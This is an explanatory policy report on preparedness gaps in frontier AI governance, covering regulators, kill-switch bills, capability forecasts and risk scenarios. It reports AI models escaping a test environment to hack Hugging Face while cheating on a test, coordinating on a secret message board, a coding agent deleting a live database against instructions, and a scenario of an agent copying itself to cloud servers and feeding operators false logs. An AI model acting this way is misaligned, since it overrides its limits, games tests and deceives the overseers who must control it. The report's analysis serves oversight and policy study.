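# Preparedness Gaps in Managing Risks from Frontier AI

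## Who manages the risks of frontier AI, and how the parts are meant to fit together

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems that are among the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can write prose and code, interpret images and operate other software, while earlier AI programs usually did one job each. Developers make such a model by passing very large amounts of data through a neural network while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished model costs almost nothing because the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

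Definitions of frontier AI differ. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), an agreement between governments, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, as well as narrow AI that could cause harm. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, available in the policy archive AGORA), a set of company pledges, covers only the general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference, uses a broader definition that includes specialised models, robots and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention). It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary also shifts with the tools and permissions that a model has.

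The choice of definition determines who has obligations. The Bletchley wording could cover a specialised biology model that the Seoul wording excludes. Even that exclusion is arguable, since Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecule as general-purpose because users can adapt them to many tasks.

### Four kinds of risk

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to help them do harm. Qiao and colleagues report that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI to imitate the voices of senior US officials, aiming to gain access to accounts, information or money. Severe misuse includes cyberattacks on infrastructure and help with biological or chemical weapons. Several developers released new models in 2025 with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models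 would help a novice build such a weapon.

Unintended behaviour is when an AI system causes harm that nobody asked for. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database after the user had asked it to pause changes. A year later OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and outside the test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities for that but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.

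Published lists of risks seldom give theft of models or data its own heading, because the damage usually comes later, when the thief misuses what was stolen. It has one here because it requires a different defence. A filter that refuses dangerous questions does not stop an employee from stealing the model's weights, and a thief who has the weights can remove the filter. Attackers can also extract sensitive information from a running system by inserting instructions into the material it reads, or tamper with a model during development so that it later behaves as they wish. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether ordinary security measures will be enough against tampering.

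The last kind of risk, effects on society at large, arises because very many people use the same systems. It has no culprit and often involves no malfunction. Examples include job losses and the gradual loss of skills. The law blog Inside Privacy cites a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. Safety tests on a single model before release are poorly suited to finding such harms.

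Other authorities classify the risks differently, which causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread adoption. But EU law uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from a general-purpose model. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid is therefore malicious use in Bengio and colleagues' scheme and a systemic risk under EU law. Qiao and colleagues sort risks by impact into five areas and point out that one incident often belongs to several.

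### The actors

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West, or Zhipu in China, decide what to train, what to test and when to release, and they hold most of the technical knowledge. At Bletchley, governments gave them "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. But developers also have incentives that work against safety. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not, and every firm has commercial reasons to keep its information private.

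Many other companies build on these models without training their own. A bank or hospital that connects a model to its records decides what the system may read, change or delete, so the developer does not make all the safety decisions. After the 2025 database deletion, for example, the coding platform separated its customers' development databases from their live ones.

Outside the companies, government testing institutes, the best known of which is the UK AI Security Institute, examine new models, often for national security risks that private firms have little expertise in. Private evaluators do similar work. METR, for instance, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Auditors have a broader job than testing models. They check an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria, using information that the public cannot see.

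Standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publish agreed methods. Regulators enforce legal duties. In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, does this for general-purpose models. When harm reaches the physical world or a computer network, police, emergency services, hospital managers, and the engineers who repair software and keep utilities running have to respond, though they may never have dealt with an AI company.

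### How the chain should work: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Defenders want it so they can repair those weaknesses, and criminals want it so they can break in before the repairs are made. In a similar case recorded by Bengio and colleagues, one developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion.

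Risk management starts with a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to act against certain risks but leaves the method open. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these include cybersecurity risks and the risks that a model manipulates people, escapes human control or undermines fundamental rights.

A standard is a published, agreed specification of how to do, measure or build something. For this model, it would set which tests the developer must run, how much effort the testers must put in and what they must record. In the EU, the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice serves part of this purpose for now. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

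The next step is assessment, which usually starts with threat modelling. Assessors work through how an attack would unfold, from scouting a target to exploiting a weakness to the theft or sabotage itself, and ask where an attacker would get stuck without help. Then they run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The results depend heavily on the test. In a contest organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3% of a high-school hacking competition in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. Models have advanced far since then, but a single score is no easier to interpret.

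If the results pass a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will require further protections, the developer adds safeguards, which make it harder to get harmful help from the system. For the flaw-finding model, the developer could use a second program to screen requests for signs of malware, close suspicious accounts, and give only vetted security firms the full version. Each safeguard has drawbacks. For example, a model that refuses every question about hacking is useless to the people who defend networks. If the developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, users can also remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored.

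Up to this point, everyone outside the company has had to rely on what the company says. An auditor should change that by reading the test records, checking that the screening program runs on live traffic, and comparing both with what the company has told its customers and the regulator. Auditing is one of the weaker parts of the system. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

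The last part is the response plan, which applies when an attacker gets past the other defenses. The developer cuts off the account and reports the incident, software makers release fixes, and emergency teams restore the systems that went down. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the regulator can demand documents, order corrective measures or fine the provider. Investigators' findings should then inform the next round of tests.

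Safety engineers call this general approach defence in depth, which means using several imperfect layers so that one catches what another misses. Bengio and colleagues draw it as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The approach works only to the extent that the layers fail independently, and several layers in this chain do not. The safeguard depends on the threshold, which in turn depends on the test. If the evaluators underrate the flaw-finding model, nobody switches on the extra protections, and an auditor who checks the company against its own rules finds everything in order. The response plan is less exposed to that error, since a hospital can restore its systems from backups whatever the developer believed about its model. It is still partly exposed, because planners prepare mostly for risks that somebody has warned them about.

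### From Bletchley to binding rules, 2023 to 2026

Most of these arrangements date from autumn 2023 or later. On 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China met the leading Western developers. A UK government (2023) statement records their shared view that governments and developers should collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The role of the public testing institutes comes from that idea.

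Companies made their first joint commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish, before the next summit in France, a safety framework explaining how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A few developers had already published frameworks in 2023, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but these frameworks were voluntary, as were the commitments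 that companies and countries made in Seoul.

Binding rules came from the EU and then California. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the world's first comprehensive legal framework on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill, SB 1047, and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how SB 53 has companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their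 claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The Hugging Face intrusion, which came to light in July 2026, just before the Commission's new powers took effect, tested both systems early. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's law did not cover the incident. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. The lawyer Mätzler sees this as a sign of active enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

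Qiao and colleagues reviewed the public record of 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

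## What it means to be unprepared

Qiao and colleagues assessed one ability at a time, so they could conclude that most countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in verification. Public claims about AI preparedness are usually much broader. Preparedness is an actor's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from a stated kind of harm by the time it could occur. A complete claim about preparedness therefore specifies who is prepared, for which scenario, with which ability, to what level, and by what date. A preparedness gap is the difference between the protective ability the scenario requires and the ability that exists.

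The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows that organizations involved in the same incident can differ in how prepared they are. Hugging Face was reasonably well prepared to catch an intruder. It detected the break-in, revoked the stolen credentials, repaired the flaws and told law enforcement, according to *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. OpenAI, whose models had broken in, was unprepared to notice that they had got out, and apparently did not know until Hugging Face described the incident publicly about a week later.

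Whether a developer counts as unprepared also depends on the severity of the threat and the date of the assessment. Detecting a model's escape after a week may be good enough if the model is only looking for the answers to a test, but not if it is attacking a hospital. OpenAI has overhauled its response system since the incident, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", so an assessment made in July may be out of date by December.

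Someone who says "the world is unprepared for AI" has not specified a scenario or an actor with the budget and legal powers to prepare for it. They may mean that no developer can guarantee how its models will behave, that governments could not contain an epidemic started with AI's help, or that labour ministries have no plan for mass redundancies. Researchers would need different evidence to check each of these claims, and different people would have to fix each problem. All three may be true, but a listener cannot tell from the original sentence what evidence would disprove it.

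To measure preparedness, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) identifies the realistic threats that would be hardest for the country to manage, the damage they would do, and the abilities the country would need to cope. It then sets a target for each ability and compares the target with the country's current ability. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and points out that the country's National Preparedness Report did not include AI.

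### Prevention, resilience, compliance and luck

Prevention makes up more of preparedness in some scenarios than in others. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the developer can still close the account and the victims can restore their systems. A government has few options left once a foreign state has stolen a model's weights, so Wasil and colleagues argue that most of the preparation for theft has to be preventive.

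Resilience is the ability to keep working through damage or recover from it, whatever the cause. Good backups give a hospital this ability, for example. Resilience is attractive when nobody knows which scenario will come, because it counts towards preparedness for many at once. It helps less when nobody can undo the harm, as when people have caught an engineered virus.

A company can also comply with the law and still be unprepared. California's frontier AI law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, so a developer could have complied fully and failed to notice its models leaving. Conversely, a company with excellent monitoring may miss a filing deadline.

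Luck is the hardest of these to separate from preparedness because both can lead to the same outcome. CNAS judged that "the world was lucky" in July. The models were trying to cheat on a test, and they reached only limited internal datasets and some service credentials. Models with a different goal could have done far more damage under the same monitoring failure. A small loss is therefore weak evidence of good protection, and a large loss doesn't prove that protection was bad, since a flood can rise higher than a sound barrier was designed to hold.

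### Two early bars, far apart

*We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) set a very high bar for preparedness. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, saw a risk of more than 10% that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive within a few years. If it did, he thought, sufficient protective measures could not realistically be ready in time. These would include information security that might take years to build. They would also require breakthroughs in alignment, the science of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and nobody could predict when those would come. He thought even decades of effort might not be enough to prepare.

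His description of an ideal policy shows the level he had in mind. He would have liked a global pause on making general-purpose AI more capable, lasting until it was clear how to go somewhat further with "negligible catastrophic risk". He gave no figure for "negligible", but he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built it soon and on the trajectory of the time. The risk would therefore have had to fall enormously under any reading of "negligible".

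Wasil and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to an AI emergency. To do so, officials have to hear about the threat, recognise it, alert senior officials and intervene in time. They examined three main scenarios: a company loses control of a system that is speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and users bypass an open-weight model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons.

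Under the reporting rules of the time, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell the government. If officials heard about it anyway, junior ones might not know whom to call and senior ones might not see why it mattered. The proposed remedies included regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators understand AI, an emergency office, written plans and drills.

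| Term | Karnofsky | Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers, scientists and governments together | The US federal government |
| Scenario | AI that transforms the world, including misaligned AI taking control | Loss of control, stolen weights, biological weapons |
| Ability | Security, alignment, early detection of dangerous abilities | Detection, escalation, response and, for weights, prevention |
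| Level | Negligible catastrophic risk | Timely and effective intervention, with no figure |
| Date | Before developers go further | Before an emergency, which may leave days or weeks to act |

A determined government could use money and organisation to close much of the gap that Wasil and colleagues describe. The sums are small by the industry's standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main hub of technical expertise on advanced AI, has about $10 million a year, and CNAS cites analyses that recommend $59 million to $100 million. But funding cannot guarantee the scientific breakthroughs on Karnofsky's list, so a country could have the hotline, the emergency office and the plans, pass every drill, and still be nowhere near ready in his sense.

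Which bar is more useful depends on whether people could recover from the harm. A well-drilled emergency office would be of little use after a misaligned system took permanent control, so only a very low probability of that outcome would be acceptable. But if most AI emergencies are more like the Hugging Face intrusion, fast detection and response would prevent most of the damage. The two works are closer on this than their bars suggest, because Wasil and colleagues also say the best time to intervene in a loss of control is before any runaway acceleration in AI research. They have the government stop development of the system within 48 hours of the warning signs.

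Later proposals aimed at governments mostly use the lower standard. For example, CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) calls for a US government that can spot emerging risks, change policy quickly and contain incidents, without imposing rules that would slow innovation. It sets no probability of catastrophe below which the country would count as prepared.

### A model copies itself to rented computers

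*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should plan around the abilities they would need in a crisis rather than around forecasts. One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Planners can ask what would happen if this occurred tonight without agreeing on how likely it is.

Suppose the model escapes its developer's test environment, as OpenAI's models did. It sends its weights to an outside server, opens an account with a cloud company using stolen payment details, and starts running there.

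The developer has the best chance of noticing an escape, because a very large file has to leave its network. But the record from 2026 is poor. OpenAI's models swapped notes on a secret message board through May and June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026). Staff eventually spotted an escape and cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later the agents broke out again, and staff did not realise until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it.

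The cloud company would see an ordinary new customer renting processors. The government would probably find out late. CNAS found no government oversight of how capable companies' internal models are, although in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of the public ones. A capable model could also hide what it was doing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which an agent feeds its operator false logs for weeks while it breaks into hundreds of organisations.

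The victim raised the alarm in July, but a model that copied itself and then avoided attention would leave no victim to report it.

**Who would be in charge?** Colgan and colleagues set out a sequence of responses, starting with the developer and passing to others as each step fails. The developer can monitor the model, revoke its credentials and switch it off, but it can't switch off a copy running on machines it doesn't control. The data centre's operator could shut down those machines if someone found them and the operator was willing. If that failed, the companies that carry the internet traffic could step in, and finally the electricity supplier. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so there are many more places to search than places that could have produced the model.

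Someone has to coordinate the response to an AI incident. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), ordering a shutdown requires knowing where the incident is coming from, what would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that means of stopping it, and how to reach them. In November 2025, CNAS was still urging the US government to name a lead agency for AI risks, and proposed CAISI. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar gap in Britain, where no one had been named as responsible for working out, across departments, which abilities an AI crisis would demand.

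Officials need no legal authority to shut down an escaped AI system if the cloud company agrees to close the account. If the company refuses or cannot be reached, their options are poor. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could swiftly and lawfully cut off the system's electricity. The realistic way to compel a shutdown is to go to court, which takes time, and backup generators may keep a data centre running after it is disconnected from the grid. Any shutdown is unlikely to work if the model can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can find it.

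A US government order has taken frontier models offline quickly once, though under very different conditions. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order probably rested on export controls, a plausible basis but one nobody had used for this purpose before. The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and chose to obey. Neither would be true of a stray copy in an American data centre, and such a copy would not obviously be an export.

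The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a system after a loss of control. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. A system that gained unauthorised access to its own weights would count as out of control. But the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so an unreleased model may not be covered. The Secretary could fix this by changing the definition of a covered company by rule. The bill also excludes events within structured testing, which is where OpenAI's models started.

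The AI kill switch bill was not yet law in late November. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). One campaigner looked to the next Congress (quoted in Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). In September, the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

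In December 2026, the US government could probably get a single copy of an AI model stopped within hours if the developer noticed it and the cloud company cooperated. If either condition failed, officials could not count on stopping it within days.

### When plans, scores and outcomes disagree

Now suppose the cloud company's billing software rejects the stolen card after six hours and closes the account. The state had no plan and came to no harm, but it was still unprepared, because no official could have found or stopped the copy, and the next stolen card may work. The cloud company did have a useful safeguard, though it was built to stop fraud.

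During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Marshall Islands, a remote Pacific state with weak health services, closed its borders early in 2020 and had no community spread until August 2022. Its remoteness was luck, but its government's ability to close the border was valuable whatever the quality of its written plans. Whether a state without a plan is unprepared therefore depends on what it could do and whether it could do it again.

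Before COVID-19, the UK had planned for pandemic influenza, which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues say the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because the preparations did not account for how people without symptoms would spread it. "Ineffective" is probably too strong, since stocks of protective equipment are useful against any respiratory virus. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also concluded, in its first report in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK's 2011 strategy concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease that would spread anyway, and included much less on stopping the spread, for instance through mass testing and contact tracing.

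The UK was prepared for influenza but not for a coronavirus, and its planners bear some responsibility because they chose the scenario. Choosing which scenarios to plan for is still a problem with AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. One of these criteria could easily exclude the risk of a model copying itself until shortly before it happened.

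Preparedness scores have also misled people. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to deal with epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. In the first year of the pandemic, both recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries.

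In 2020 Abbey and colleagues found that the index did not predict how the OECD's mostly wealthy members fared early in the pandemic. In a larger study of 177 countries, published in the *Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and rates of infection, or of death among the infected, after adjusting for factors such as age. Higher trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with lower infection rates.

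The index's makers had two replies. The first, which Nuzzo, Bell and Cameron, who had worked on the index, made about the United States in 2020, was that a score measures capacity, which leaders may fail to use. This is fair, but it is also a reason not to read the score as a measure of preparedness, because capacity protects people only if their government uses it.

The second, stronger reply was statistical. Poor countries tend to have younger populations and to record a smaller share of their deaths, which makes low-scoring countries look more successful than they were. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the index, corrected for both and used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. After these changes, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. The United States was still an exception, with more deaths than its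 score would suggest.

The index was therefore more informative than the early studies implied, though a high score did not guarantee that a particular country would do well. Epidemiologists could compare the scores with millions of deaths in nearly 200 countries. Ratings of national readiness for AI are harder to correct in this way because AI has so far produced no comparable record of emergencies.

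## The argument that the world is unprepared, and the objections to it

With so few AI emergencies to learn from, people who call the world unprepared have to argue from premises. Their case usually comes down to four:

1. Frontier AI can enable severe harm, or soon will.
2. Present protections would not reliably stop that harm.
3. Protections take longer to build than dangerous capabilities take to arrive.
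4. Some of the harms are too large or too permanent for people to learn from by trial and error.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to establish a preparedness gap today. Premise 3 is a reason to think the gap will not close on its own, and premise 4 is a reason not to wait. Someone who rejects only premise 4 could agree that the world is unprepared and still be fairly relaxed about it, because societies have often built protections after the harm occurred. Much of aviation safety, for example, came from investigating crashes.

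### Severe harm from a technology that spreads slowly

The automated intrusion of November 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face are evidence for premise 1, although the reported damage from both was far from catastrophic. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Developers could not rule out the danger, but a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026 found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices' success at a core set of laboratory tasks.

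The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has members from all five UN regions, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His claim is weaker than premise 1, because the lack of a guarantee does not show that a system can cause such harm. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel's warnings and that report's are not entirely independent.

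*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case against urgency. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, and they argue that this last step is slow. Factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions decades to adjust. They use "normal" to include technologies with effects as large as those of electricity and the internet.

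Adoption figures support both sides. Bengio and colleagues found that AI spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week by early 2026. But a weekly user may use AI very little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the share of work tasks done with AI's help at 5.7% at the end of 2025.

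Slow adoption protects society from harms that need wide adoption, such as mass redundancies or the gradual loss of skills. It helps much less against misuse, because a criminal needs only an account and does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. It does not help at all when a model causes harm during its developer's own tests, before any customer has adopted it, as OpenAI's did in July. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an attacker still has to get past outside defences, such as email filters or controls on laboratory materials. That is a good reply, but it concerns how well protections work, so it belongs under premise 2.

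### How far capabilities move in the time it takes to write a rule

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of AI's pace. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

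If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, a rule that takes two years to write would span about 6.7 doublings. The models in use when the rule takes effect would have time horizons about 100 times as long as those of the models its drafters studied. Two years is a realistic figure. The Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models two years after the Act entered into force, and drafting the Act had already taken years.

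The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, and 131 days, or a little over 4 months, for the period since 2023. The UN panel's range is 4 to 7 months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length | What 27 hours would become |
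|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 11-fold | 7 weeks of full-time work |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | 43 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | about 100-fold | 69 weeks |

A legislature that wanted to finish its rule before growth exceeded tenfold would have 23 months at the slowest of these rates and 12 months at the fastest.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Even so, an error in the doubling time compounds. Over two years, a doubling time 10% shorter than 3.6 months gives growth of about 170-fold, and one 10% longer gives about 67-fold. The horizons are much less certain than the doubling time. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks often introduces an error of a factor of two in either direction,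 and in January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. But the lead-time calculation uses only the growth rate, which would not change if an error doubled every model's horizon.

A hundredfold rise in the length of tasks a model can complete does not imply a hundredfold rise in danger. The time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, regardless of how harmful the task is. Tidying up a company's accounting software may take a week and harm nobody, while a fraudster with a cloned voice can empty a bank account in a two-minute call. Danger also tends to rise in steps. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes a skilled attacker 20 hours, a model whose time horizon grows from one minute to ten adds little to the risk, but one whose time horizon grows from ten hours to forty may add a lot. An attacker may also need money, materials or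 physical access, which a longer time horizon does not provide.

Models also do best on the kind of work that is easiest to score. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and so developers can train models on them. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models had nonetheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

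Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own employees' use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was also widening. Critics have objected that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which publishes less, may be well ahead. Naam's figures are still a strong reason not to read the time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers. Many people who share the graph on social media read it that way, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

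The frequent failures of AI systems are less reassuring when the concern is attacks. An employer has little use for an assistant that fails half the time, but a criminal can run a thousand attempts and profit from a single success, provided that failed attempts are cheap and do not expose the criminal.

The pace of AI progress could also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

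Premise 3 also concerns how long protections take to put in place, which varies enormously. A developer can close an account in minutes and retrain a filter in days or weeks, but laws, agreed standards and secure data centres take years. A law can stay useful through many doublings if it sets a duty and leaves the method open, as the EU's does. The lead-time calculation is therefore most worrying for protections that depend on a detailed description of what models can do, because the description will be out of date before anyone can enforce them. The UN panel's central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, is a version of premise 3 that does not distinguish these protections from the others.

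### The record of forecasts

Slow protections would matter less if people could see dangerous capabilities coming years ahead, because governments could start early, but recent predictions have been poor. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

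Todd also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

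Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a takeoff to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that to about 75%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By mid-August, only one of the five it had settled had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

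Most of these results fit a pattern of fast invention and slow adoption, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models do on tests and to overestimate how soon they will replace people at work. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. A labour ministry therefore probably has more time to prepare than the headlines suggest, while a team guarding against misuse has less than the experts thought in 2025.

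The record is thin, though, because Todd's forecasts cover 18 months and mostly depend on the same underlying trend, which makes them closer to one surprise than to a dozen. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the ones that made his forecasts too slow, and a forecaster who overcorrects could predict progress that is too fast next time.

### Acting before the evidence is in

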